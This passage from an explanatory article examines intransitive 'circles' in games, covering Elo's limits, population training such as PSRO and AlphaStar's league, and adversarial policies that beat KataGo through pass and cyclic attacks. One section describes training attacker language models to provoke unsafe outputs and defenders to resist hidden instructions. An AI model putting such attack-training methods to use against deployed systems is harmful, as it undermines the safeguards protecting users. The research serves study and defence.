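A large circular part doesn't always mean that there is a circle, because it contains everything that differences between ratings miss. Suppose player 1 wins 55 per cent of games against both player 2 and player 3, while player 2 always beats player 3. Player 1 has the edge over both, so there is no circle. Yet the row averages put player 2 first, with 0.30 to player 1's 0.07, and every pairing has a circular part of 0.33. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo ratings misrank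 players in the same way when results follow this pattern.

### How ordinary opponents hide a circle

Now add more amateurs to the three-player example. All of them lose to the program, beat the adversary and break even with one another.

| Number of amateurs | Program's rating | Adversary's rating | Circular share of the squared results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 0.76 | −0.76 | 34% |
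| 98 | 0.97 | −0.97 | 4% |

With 98 amateurs, the ratings put the program first and the adversary last, and they correctly predict every result except the one between those two. That pairing accounts for almost all of the remaining circular part. Adding amateurs has changed only the average. The adversary still beats the program 95 times in 100, so the program is exactly as exploitable as before.

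Elo ratings have the same weakness. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo is essentially the same row average, taken over the logarithms of the odds of winning. It also points out that adding copies of an opponent a player beats can inflate that player's Elo rating.

Elo ratings also depend on who plays whom. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that unless the true win rates fit Elo's formula exactly, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect all the players. In the Go circle, such schedules can put any of the three players first, even if nobody plays differently. Suppose each favourite wins 95 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 510 Elo points. If the program and the adversary never meet,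 the program finishes first, about 1,020 points above the adversary. If the program and the amateur never meet, the amateur comes first and the program last. If the amateur and the adversary never meet, the adversary comes first.

KataGo earned its reputation before it had faced an adversary like the one Wang and colleagues built. Balduzzi and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a player who seems inferior may belong to a circle that nobody has seen in full. A player who seems to be the best may belong to one too.

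Go programs had in fact already formed a circle, in results that the AlphaGo team published in 2016. A version of AlphaGo that used its value network won 70 per cent of games against a version that used its policy network. The policy version won every game against Zen, an older program, and Zen won 60 per cent against the value version. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings. In their 2018 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues fixed this by giving each player two extra numbers, x and y, and adding a circular term to the rating difference:

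log odds that i beats j = rᵢ − rⱼ + (xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ)

With the extra term, the formula picked the right winner all three times.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that circles die out as play improves. If so, a circle among the programs of 2016 would matter less. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the amount of intransitivity, or how much strategies beat one another in circles, as its width. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone. It is wide in the middle, where players of similar strength have different styles that can counter one another. It narrows again near the top because the strongest players win through skill whatever their opponent's style.

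"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each player first fills its own half of the board, 180 points, in an order that encodes an identity number. There are enough possible orders to send about 1,000 bits. Both players then look up their two numbers in a shared table of who should win, and the designated loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a circle through all the strategies.

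Nobody would play like this to win, and Czarnecki and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't establish the rest of the shape. They investigated the rest with experiments. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 pure strategies that behave differently, so they sampled about 1,000 players per game. The players were search programs that looked ahead by different numbers of moves, each in many randomised copies, along with some designed to lose. The games were tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, and small versions of Hex, Quoridor and Go. They also used existing results from 900 StarCraft II agents that DeepMind had trained for its AlphaStar project.

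"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" measures width using each game's table of results between players. It finds an equilibrium mixture of players, which no single player beats on average, choosing the most evenly spread one if several qualify. The players in this mixture form the top cluster. Removing them and repeating the calculation gives the next cluster, and so on down. A cluster with many players means that many styles counter one another at that level.

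In all these games the clusters were largest in the middle and shrank towards both ends. The method doesn't produce this shape automatically, since in Blotto, a game in which players secretly divide troops among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing towards the top. In a separate calculation for tic-tac-toe, which needed no sampling, the length of circle that the proof guarantees fell quickly as players searched deeper. That length is only a lower bound, so longer circles could remain.

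These experiments provide little evidence about full-size Go. The Go boards were 3 by 3 and 4 by 4, with hardly any room for the large ring-shaped groups that KataGo misjudges. More importantly, none of the board-game players had trained to beat any other player in the sample. Varying the depth of search produces weak and strong players, but it is unlikely to produce one that is weak in general yet able to beat one particular strong opponent. The StarCraft agents did include exploiters, which DeepMind had trained to find weaknesses in the others. Czarnecki and colleagues note that intransitivity began to emerge in that population when the exploiters joined.

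### Circles in human chess

Human chess games are a more natural test because people play to win and adapt to one another. In 2022 researchers examined more than a billion games from the chess servers Lichess and FICS, using the Nash clusters described above and a count of rock-paper-scissors triples. They found the spinning-top shape, and also that players tended to improve less at ratings where intransitivity was high, perhaps because learning to beat one style left them open to another.

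*JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) and among saved versions of a self-play xiangqi program. Cyclic triples were most common among the program's versions that won 40 to 60 per cent of their games.

Arithmetic explains part of that last result. To belong to a triple, a player needs one opponent it beats and another that beats it. With 100 opponents, a player that beats 50 can belong to at most 50 × 50 = 2,500 triples. A player that beats 95 can belong to at most 475, and one that beats everybody can't belong to any. So a count of triples plotted against average win rate tends to taper at both ends in any game. The Nash clusters are better evidence because they don't taper in every game, and didn't in Blotto.

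Bertrand and colleagues studied 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players, one rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. They described each player by two numbers, roughly strength and consistency. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. StarCraft results were less transitive than the chess results, even for pairs who had played more than 200 games.

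This result agrees with the spinning top, but it concerns only the largest pattern in the data, so smaller circles could still exist. Pairs who meet more than 80 times are also unusual. All the players were human, so the chess data cover skill levels well below those of the best programs.

### Do the Go defeats refute the spinning top?

Wang and colleagues think their results count against the hypothesis that games become more transitive as skill increases. If it were true, they reason, comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, but they found "significant non-transitivity". The circle has also persisted after further training, since *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new adversaries beat versions of KataGo that had trained against earlier ones.

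Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis implies about individual players. In an early, simplified version of their model, Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Players who beat one another in a circle must then share a layer. The Go circle would put a superhuman program, an amateur and an opponent that loses to amateurs in the same layer, so a player's layer would be a poor measure of skill.

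But Czarnecki and colleagues use clusters because, they say, real games don't have such neat layers. They prove that each cluster at least breaks even against every lower one when both sides choose their best mixture of members. A member of a higher cluster may still lose to a member of a lower one, but the theorem holds for any table of results, so no defeat could contradict it. The hypothesis itself is about the size of the clusters, and a single circle of three is small.

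It is less clear whether the adversary is near the top, because two ways of ranking players disagree. By average results it is weak, since it loses to most amateurs. On this view the circle links a very strong player to a very weak one, and isn't evidence of how strong players do against each other. Clustering, however, puts the adversary at the top. For the program, the amateur and the adversary, the equilibrium mixture has weights of about 34, 31 and 34 per cent, so all three are in the top cluster. If we add a professional who beats the amateur and the adversary but loses to the program, the professional replaces the amateur in the top cluster and the amateur drops to the second. The adversary stays in the top cluster, even though it always loses to the amateur and has the worst average score of the four.

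By the measure Czarnecki and colleagues chose, the top of this group contains a circle. That fits Wang and colleagues' reading but doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which allows small clusters near the top. The strongest players of 3-by-3 Go also formed small clusters.

The top of this small group may also be far below the best possible play in Go. If a player who beat all four joined, they would all move down a cluster. KataGo is certainly far stronger than human players. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but only with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to 华侨网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Nobody knows how far KataGo is from perfect play. In chess, *Diversifying AI* (2023) notes that the best engines were still getting stronger every season and blundered when they had little time to search, so they may not be close to optimal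 play either. If KataGo is still in the wide part of the spinning top, the hypothesis could still be right, but it would give no reassurance about any existing program, because a superhuman program could still be at a level where strategies beat one another in circles.

In one sense, circles can't disappear until play is perfect. However strong an imperfect program is, if it never varies its moves, it loses to some fixed sequence of moves, whichever colour it plays. A player who has memorised one such sequence for each colour, and otherwise moves at random, beats the program every time but loses to almost any amateur. The program beats amateurs, which completes the circle.

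Wang and colleagues added the finding that an attacker could discover a circle with far less computation than KataGo's training had used, and that the circle didn't depend on a single memorised game. They took the circle as a sign that their adversary was exploiting a specific weakness. A search like this doesn't show how common circles are among strong players, which is what the width of the spinning top measures.

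KataGo's defeats count more against the practical advice that Czarnecki and colleagues draw from the shape. They suggest that programs that start out strong, for instance because they use search, need less elaborate training against varied opponents, since there are fewer circles at higher skill. They also warn that a learning algorithm may find very weak strategies that happen to beat the opponents it is given, and that programs may suffer more from circles than people do. KataGo's case supports the warning more than the advice, because a weak adversary beat it even though it used search.

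## Does training against a population of opponents remove exploitable strategies?

If strategies beat one another in a cycle, a program that practises only against its latest version may never face the strategy that beats it. Population methods therefore train each new player against a varied set of opponents. The set may include exploiters, which train only to find weaknesses in the others. In a small game this can produce unexploitable play. In larger games it has made some programs harder to exploit, but new opponents trained to beat them have usually still succeeded.

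### A growing set of policies

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the general recipe, which they call policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is any procedure that supplies a best response. PSRO starts with one policy per player and repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies in the set against one another and record the average results in a table.
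2. Calculate an equilibrium mixture for the small game in which players may choose only among these policies.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn at random from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the set and go back to step 1.

The process stops when step 3 finds no policy that gains anything against the mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock alone, that takes three rounds:

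| Round | Policies in the set | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Its gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | always rock | paper | 1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | always paper | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | a third each | none gains | 0 |

Fictitious play needed about 6,600 versions to bring exploitability below 0.01 in this game. PSRO reached exactly zero with three policies because it calculates the weights instead of letting them build up through repetition.

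In a finite game, PSRO with exact best responses always ends with an unexploitable mixture. It stops when no policy in the whole game gains against the current mixture, which means by definition that the mixture has zero exploitability. Until then, each round adds a new policy, because no policy already in the set gains against the set's equilibrium mixture. A finite game has finitely many pure policies, so the process has to end.

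Step 2 can also weight the policies by other rules. PSRO becomes the endless cycle from rock to paper to scissors if all the weight goes on the newest policy, and it becomes fictitious play if all earlier policies get equal weight.

The equilibrium of the small game can be a poor strategy in the full game. In the second round of the example, only rock and paper are available, so the equilibrium is to always play paper, which loses every game to scissors. A mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper would lose only a third of a point per game to its worst opponent, the smallest such loss any mixture of the two can achieve. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call this minimum the population exploitability of the set. It falls from 1 to 1/3 to 0 over the three rounds, while the exploitability of the equilibrium mixture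 stays at 1 until the last round.

### Where the guarantee weakens

In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO had to add all three strategies before it could stop. Adding every strategy would be impossible even in tic-tac-toe. But Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that many larger games have equilibria that mix relatively few strategies, so a small set might be enough.

Finding that small set can still take a very long time. Zhang and colleagues consider every rule that chooses the mixture in step 2 using only the results among policies already in the set, including the equilibrium rule and fictitious play's equal weights. For any such rule, they construct games in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy. This can happen even when the equilibrium is a single pure strategy, as it is for the winning colour in Go. In a game with 100 strategies, PSRO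 could need 99 additions, while a rule with access to the whole game would need at most three. These games are built to be difficult, and real ones may be easier, but the theorem shows that no rule of this kind works quickly in every game.

Global PSRO trains several candidate policies in each round, estimates the population exploitability with each one added, and keeps the candidate that lowers it most. In the paper's experiments, it reached lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO with significantly fewer additions to the population. The proof that it eventually reaches an equilibrium still assumes exact best responses.

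In a large game, step 3 trains a neural network, and nobody knows how close the result comes to a best response. Suppose the trained policy's payoff is always within ε of a best response's. When the policy gains nothing against the mixture, a true best response could still gain up to ε, so the mixture's exploitability is at most ε. In Go, one overlooked winning sequence can make ε as large as 2, which is the maximum exploitability, so the bound rules nothing out. PSRO stops when training fails to find a winning response, whether the mixture is unexploitable or the search was poor.

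The new policy also practises only in positions that arise in play against the mixture. Lanctot and colleagues point out that responses to equilibrium mixtures may therefore fail to generalise to other parts of the game. They compensate by giving every policy in the set at least a small chance of selection. This exposes the new policy to more positions, but only those that arise against policies already in the set.

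### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar was a far larger attempt to train against a population. It played StarCraft II, a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. Each player controls one of three races with different units. A player has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and many strategies have a specific counter.

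In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained networks to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games, and then trained them against one another for 44 days. According to DeepMind's web article *AlphaStar* (2019), even fictitious play had not produced strong enough agents. The team based its solution on how people practise with friends, where a useful training partner exposes a friend's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

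Twelve agents learned at the same time, four for each race. The league regularly saved frozen copies of them as further opponents, and by the end it had created almost 900 distinct players. The agents differed in whom they played, when the league saved a copy, and whether they then went back to the original human-imitating network:

| Agent | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Return to the imitating network |
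|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (one per race) | current main agents and all past players | at fixed intervals | never |
| Main exploiter (one per race) | main agents, current or past | after beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or when time runs out | always |
| League exploiter (two per race) | all past players | after beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or when time runs out | one time in four |

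Resetting the exploiters to the imitating network keeps them varied. They don't have to be good all-round players, and many of their strategies would lose to a prepared opponent. The adversary that beat KataGo was similar in this way, but AlphaStar's main agents went on to train against the exploiters.

A main agent played 35 per cent of its games against current main agents and 50 per cent against past players of every kind. The other 15 per cent were against past main exploiters and old main agents that it could no longer beat. When it drew a past player, the chance of drawing a particular one was proportional to

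(1 − w)^k

where w is the agent's win rate against that player and k is a constant. Suppose an agent beats four past players in 100, 90, 50 and 20 per cent of games. With k = 2, it would meet them in about 0, 1, 28 and 71 per cent of these games. Fictitious play would give each of them 25 per cent.

Vinyals and colleagues describe this rule as a smooth approximation to optimising for the worst case, whereas fictitious play optimises the average. A learner training against a uniform mixture could lose every game to a rare strategy with little effect on its average result. Under AlphaStar's rule, that strategy takes up a large part of training until the agent can beat it. AlphaStar's training therefore included something like the maximum over opponents that is missing from AlphaZero's loss, but only over the players in the league.

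Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* gives a small example of the effect, a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in its defensive wall of buildings. Oriol Vinyals credited this to reinforcement learning in general, but especially to the exploiters.

### What the exploiters added

To see which parts of the league mattered, the team ran shorter experiments on one map with one race. They rated the main agents against a fixed set of test opponents. They also scored whole leagues by letting each one play its equilibrium mixture against another league's:

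| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative performance of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

The exploiters improved both measures. On the second, which Vinyals and colleagues use for exploitability, the league with both kinds of exploiter scored ten times as high as the league with neither.

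Another experiment left out the exploiters and changed only how the main agents drew their opponents. Pure self-play produced a rating of 1519, compared with 1143 for fictitious play, but its agents lost more of their ability to beat past versions. Their win rate against whichever past version beat them most often averaged 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for fictitious play. An even split between self-play and the weighted draw produced a rating of 1540 and a worst win rate of about 71 per cent.

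In the full league, newer main agents consistently beat older ones. Vinyals and colleagues looked for circles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time, and found about 3,000,000 with at least one exploiter but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Nine of the twelve learners were exploiters. If exploiters also supplied three quarters of the players, about one in 64 groups of three would contain only main agents, but only about one in 15,000 of the circles did. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games*, a later analysis of 888 of these players, likewise found that the specialised exploiters formed their own cluster.

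This is good evidence that the main agents stopped cycling through the strategies that had appeared in the league. It is weaker evidence about exploitability, because all the comparisons are between players from the team's own training runs. None of them tested a finished main agent, frozen, against a new opponent trained solely to beat it. The league scores also describe a mixture of many players, while people who played AlphaStar online faced a single main agent.

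### AlphaStar against people

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online server. The networks trained only to imitate human play ranked above 84 per cent of human players. After league training, the main agents ranked above 99.8 per cent and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races.

The final AlphaStar agents played 30 games with each race under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study them. The same was true of DeepNash on Gravon. The AlphaStar team had ended an earlier round of testing after people worked out which account was AlphaStar's. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure" how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

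In December 2018, a preliminary version won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. A prototype with a more limited view of the map then lost a game to Komincz. After the later version reached Grandmaster level, Komincz told DeepMind that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

A league can correct only the weaknesses its exploiters find, and AlphaStar's exploiters probably missed some. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, from 2023, gave each exploiter a specific goal instead of leaving it to find its own way to win. These exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses, both in the main agent and in the league as a whole.

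### OpenAI Five in public play

OpenAI Five used a simpler population, with no exploiters. It played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. One network controlled all five heroes on a side, so training was still a contest between two policies.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the latest version of the program played itself in 80 per cent of games and past versions in the other 20 per cent. Past versions were included to prevent forgetting, which the paper calls strategy collapse. Each win over a past version lowered the score that determined how often that version was chosen as an opponent, while a loss left the score unchanged. Training therefore shifted towards the opponents that were still hard to beat, as in AlphaStar's league.

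In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to find out whether creative or unusual play could exploit it consistently. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, counting as wins the 3,140 that people abandoned, often because they were losing. It won 99.0 per cent of the games that people finished.

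Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 won at least once, for a total of 42 wins. One team won ten games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), so the other 28 teams shared 32 wins, and nearly all of them won only once.

Ten wins are too many to explain by luck. A team with a 1 per cent chance in each game would need about 1,000 games to win ten, and at 45 minutes a game there was time for fewer than 130. So the team that won ten either was far stronger than most or had found a strategy that worked repeatedly. We can't tell which from the number of wins, but general strength clearly mattered, since GamesBeat reports that most of the 115 players who beat OpenAI Five held the game's Immortal rank.

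### Training a new opponent to attack

A more direct test is to freeze the finished player and train a new opponent against it. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) reports this test in two small games. In earlier work, Gleave and others had retrained a player against one adversary, which protected it from that adversary but not from a new one. The same thing later happened in Go. Czempin and Gleave suspected that the player had met too few kinds of opponent, so they trained against a population of opponents, which all had the same design and goal and differed only in their random starting weights.

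The first game was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. The victims trained for 25 million steps. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outscore victims trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to outscore a victim trained with 80 opponents. Each of those opponents had trained for as long as the victim, so the defender used about 80 times as much computation to roughly double the attacker's training. Each extra opponent also helped less as the population grew.

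The results were noisy, and not all of them showed an advantage for population training. Some self-play victims happened to be hard to attack. Adversaries that kept training against self-play victims got worse on average, while those that kept training against population-trained victims eventually beat them on average.

Population training worked better in Simple Push, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. Training against two opponents protected the victim as well as training against 16. An adversary needed at least as much training as the victim to gain an advantage, and that advantage stayed small. But this was an easier test, because attacks had failed even against self-play victims until Czempin and Gleave added a message channel that had no direct effect on the game and that a perfect player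 would ignore.

Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many positions it has. If so, population training could be feasible in some very large games. They do not establish how the number of opponents needed grows with a game's complexity.

Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, tested PSRO itself, alongside self-play and fictitious play, in six two-player video games. They froze the results and trained new opponents against them. For PSRO, the new opponent faced the final equilibrium mixture. The table gives the new opponent's best average score against the least exploitable result of each method, and a score above zero means that it came out ahead:

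| Game | Self-play | Fictitious self-play | Neural fictitious self-play | PSRO | Nash DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slime Volley | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.20 |
| Boxing | 68.89 | 89.30 | 27.63 | 85.20 | −74.57 |
| Double Dunk | 5.75 | 6.03 | 2.61 | 6.95 | −0.25 |
| Pong | 4.84 | 5.34 | 3.59 | 5.02 | −1.72 |
| Tennis | 4.35 | 2.87 | 3.11 | 3.48 | −0.35 |
| Surround | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 1.03 |

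New opponents beat PSRO's mixture in five of the six games. In four of them, the mixture lost by slightly more than plain self-play did, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In Boxing, self-play sometimes produced an agent that hid in a corner, which can work against opponents that have never learned to look there. A new opponent learned to reach the corner and then won by a wide margin.

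None of this contradicts the proof for PSRO, which assumes exact best responses and as many rounds as necessary. Ding and colleagues blame the way PSRO and fictitious play treat a whole policy as a single choice, like rock or paper, and the number of such choices grows exponentially with the length of the game. In their own method, Nash DQN, a network estimates the result of every pair of moves the two players could make at a given position, and the program calculates an equilibrium for that small table of estimates.

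A new opponent's negative score against Nash DQN doesn't establish that Nash DQN is unexploitable. The six games are symmetric, so an opponent can always average zero by copying the policy it faces. The new opponent that scored −74.57 in Boxing therefore fell far short of a best response. When Ding and colleagues repeated the attacks with five times as much training, Nash DQN remained hard to exploit in most of the games, but not in Double Dunk.

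The exact measurements by Rudolph and colleagues in 2025 also showed no advantage for neural fictitious play over well-tuned self-play.

### Attack and defence in language models

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to language models, training one model to provoke unsafe behaviour and another to resist. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model in both roles. They proved that if training reached a Nash equilibrium, the defender would answer every prompt safely, as judged by the model that scores the answers. An exact equilibrium is difficult to reach in practice, but letting both sides keep learning still helped. Attackers trained against a fixed defender settled into a few patterns, while those trained against a learning defender produced attacks that were 17.8 per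 cent more varied. The defenders also became more robust than models trained on a fixed collection of attacks. At OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker against several learning defenders at once so that it would not overfit to any one of them. The attacker changed its strategies as the defenders improved, and it also succeeded against defenders that were not used in its training. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, its most robust model up to that point against instructions hidden in the material a model reads, but Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

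## How were superhuman Go programs beaten by opponents that play Go badly?

Like Czempin and Gleave in Laser Tag, the researchers who beat KataGo trained a new opponent against a frozen player. Freezing the player makes the opponent's task much easier because its rival no longer adapts. The two-player game becomes a single-player problem, like getting out of a maze, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the best response.

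This kind of attack worked on simulated robots before anyone tried it on Go programs.

### Robots that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked players of several contests between simulated robots. In one, called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. Each robot's network receives the positions of the other robot's joints. The victims had trained by self-play, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3 per cent of that.

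An ordinary blocker trained by self-play stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games. The adversary stopped the runner in 86 per cent and never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without the adversary touching it.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of its games against the adversary, but it did worse against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 per cent. So the adversary had been winning through what the runner's network received as input, not by getting in the way. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough, since opponents that lay still or moved at random won less than 1 per cent of games in this contest.

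A policy like this is called an adversarial policy. It beats a particular victim by exploiting that victim's errors, using only legal moves, without being strong in general.

The attack didn't always work so well. In a sumo contest, where a robot loses if it falls over, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary beat two other victims in 62 and 45 per cent of games, less often than the best ordinary opponents did. These robots were also far below human skill, and a small error in a leg movement can topple them. A Go program chooses among a few hundred separate moves and beats every human, so it could well have been much harder to beat.

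### A learned best response to AlphaZero

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) introduced a general tool for learning a best response to a frozen player. The tool trains a network using tree search, much as AlphaZero does, except that the search uses the frozen player's own policy to choose that player's moves. It was first tested in small games where a computer can calculate the exact best response, and it usually won at least 95 per cent as much as that response would have.

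In Go, the attack targeted two copies of AlphaZero that differed only in how the value head had learned. The first had trained on the final results of games, as in the original paper, and the second on value estimates from 25 steps later. Both used 800 visits per move. The second copy was stronger and won about 77 per cent of its games against the first. But the learned opponent won roughly 40 per cent of its games against the second copy and only 20 per cent against the first. Choosing between the copies by playing them against each other would therefore have favoured the one that was easier to exploit.

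Training against progressively stronger victims greatly improved the attack. The opponent first played AlphaZero with a single search visit, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Starting with weaker victims let it win some games early on. If it had lost every game, it would have had no information about which of its moves were better. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90 per cent after this training. Wang and colleagues give the rate as 90 per cent against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits.

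It is hard to say whether this copy of AlphaZero was superhuman. AlphaZero is proprietary, and the copy had never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through three chains of other programs, and their estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly better than the best human. The tool can also miss large weaknesses. It won 1,259 mBB per hand against a reconstruction of the poker program Slumbot, while Lisý and Bowling's much simpler attacker had won about 4,000 against the original once they restricted the attacker's early bets.

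### How to train an opponent for KataGo

KataGo was a better target because anyone can download it and its strength is not in doubt. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move, and that at 512 visits it is more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked human.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but could not see the network's parameters. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, and KataGo's network stayed the same throughout. These conditions are realistic for an attack on any program that people can run on their own computers.

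The training loop was AlphaZero's, with four changes.

In ordinary self-play, the network learns from both sides' moves. The adversary instead played against KataGo and learned only from its own turns. Learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary also used a different search. An ordinary search uses the program's own network for both sides and favours the opponent's best replies. The adversary's search instead drew KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy head. Suppose a trap wins (+1) if KataGo answers wrongly and loses (−1) if it answers correctly, and KataGo's policy head gives the wrong answer a probability of 90 per cent. An ordinary search will value the trap at close to −1. The adversarial search values it at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the adversary sets the trap.

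This model is accurate when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. That version requires too much computation at high visit counts. An adversary with 600 visits, facing KataGo with 4,096, would need up to about 2.5 million network evaluations for one move, so they mostly used the model without search.

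The adversary's network started from random parameters, partly because the attacker couldn't copy KataGo's and partly to make training more likely to find weaknesses in KataGo than to produce another strong player. The network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, and used about one forty-eighth as much computation per position.

Finally, the adversary trained against increasingly strong victims, as in the attack on AlphaZero. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an early one and move to a later one whenever its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50 per cent and later 75. After reaching the newest network, it played against that network with more and more visits.

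### The pass attack

The first adversary trained for the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the newest KataGo network playing without search. Without search, that network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player.

The adversary won by staking out one corner and scattering stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules, the adversary's corner counted in full, but much of KataGo's territory did not count because the adversary's stones were still in it. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed in 247 and lost all of those. On average, its network predicted a win by about 134 points just before the losing pass, and KataGo then lost by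 86.

KataGo lost these games under rules it had trained on. Wang and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that the adversary had found a quirk of the scoring rule, and that a human referee would have awarded the games to KataGo because it passed where any sensible human would. They say that KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, that this set was at least as common in training as any other, and that the network receives the rules in force as input. They had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass as a human would.

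I think that reply is right about exploitability, which depends on the payoffs the rules assign. But the pass attack is little evidence of whether KataGo misjudges fights between groups of stones, which is what most people mean by playing Go badly. A small amount of search also removed the weakness. When the adversary used the simpler model of KataGo, its win rate fell to 15 per cent once KataGo had 8 visits. With the full model, it won 88 per cent at 8 visits and 8 per cent at 16, and by 32 visits the attack had stopped working.

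Without search, KataGo lost to much cruder opponents. A program that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45 per cent of its games as White against the newest network. An older network, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves anywhere. Both attacks failed almost completely when KataGo searched with just four visits per move.

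Wang and colleagues fixed the passing problem with a hand-coded patch that forbids KataGo to pass until its only remaining legal moves are inside provably safe territory. The patched program won about 46 per cent of games against the original, so it was nearly as strong, and it beat the pass adversary in all 1,000 games.

The patch introduced a small weakness. In a standoff called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. The right move is sometimes to pass, which the patched program couldn't do. One adversary, which had started from an early KataGo network instead of random parameters, learned to set up such standoffs. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original.

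### The cyclic attack

A second adversary, again trained from random parameters but now against the patched program, turned out very different. It uses the cyclic attack, in which it leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the ring.

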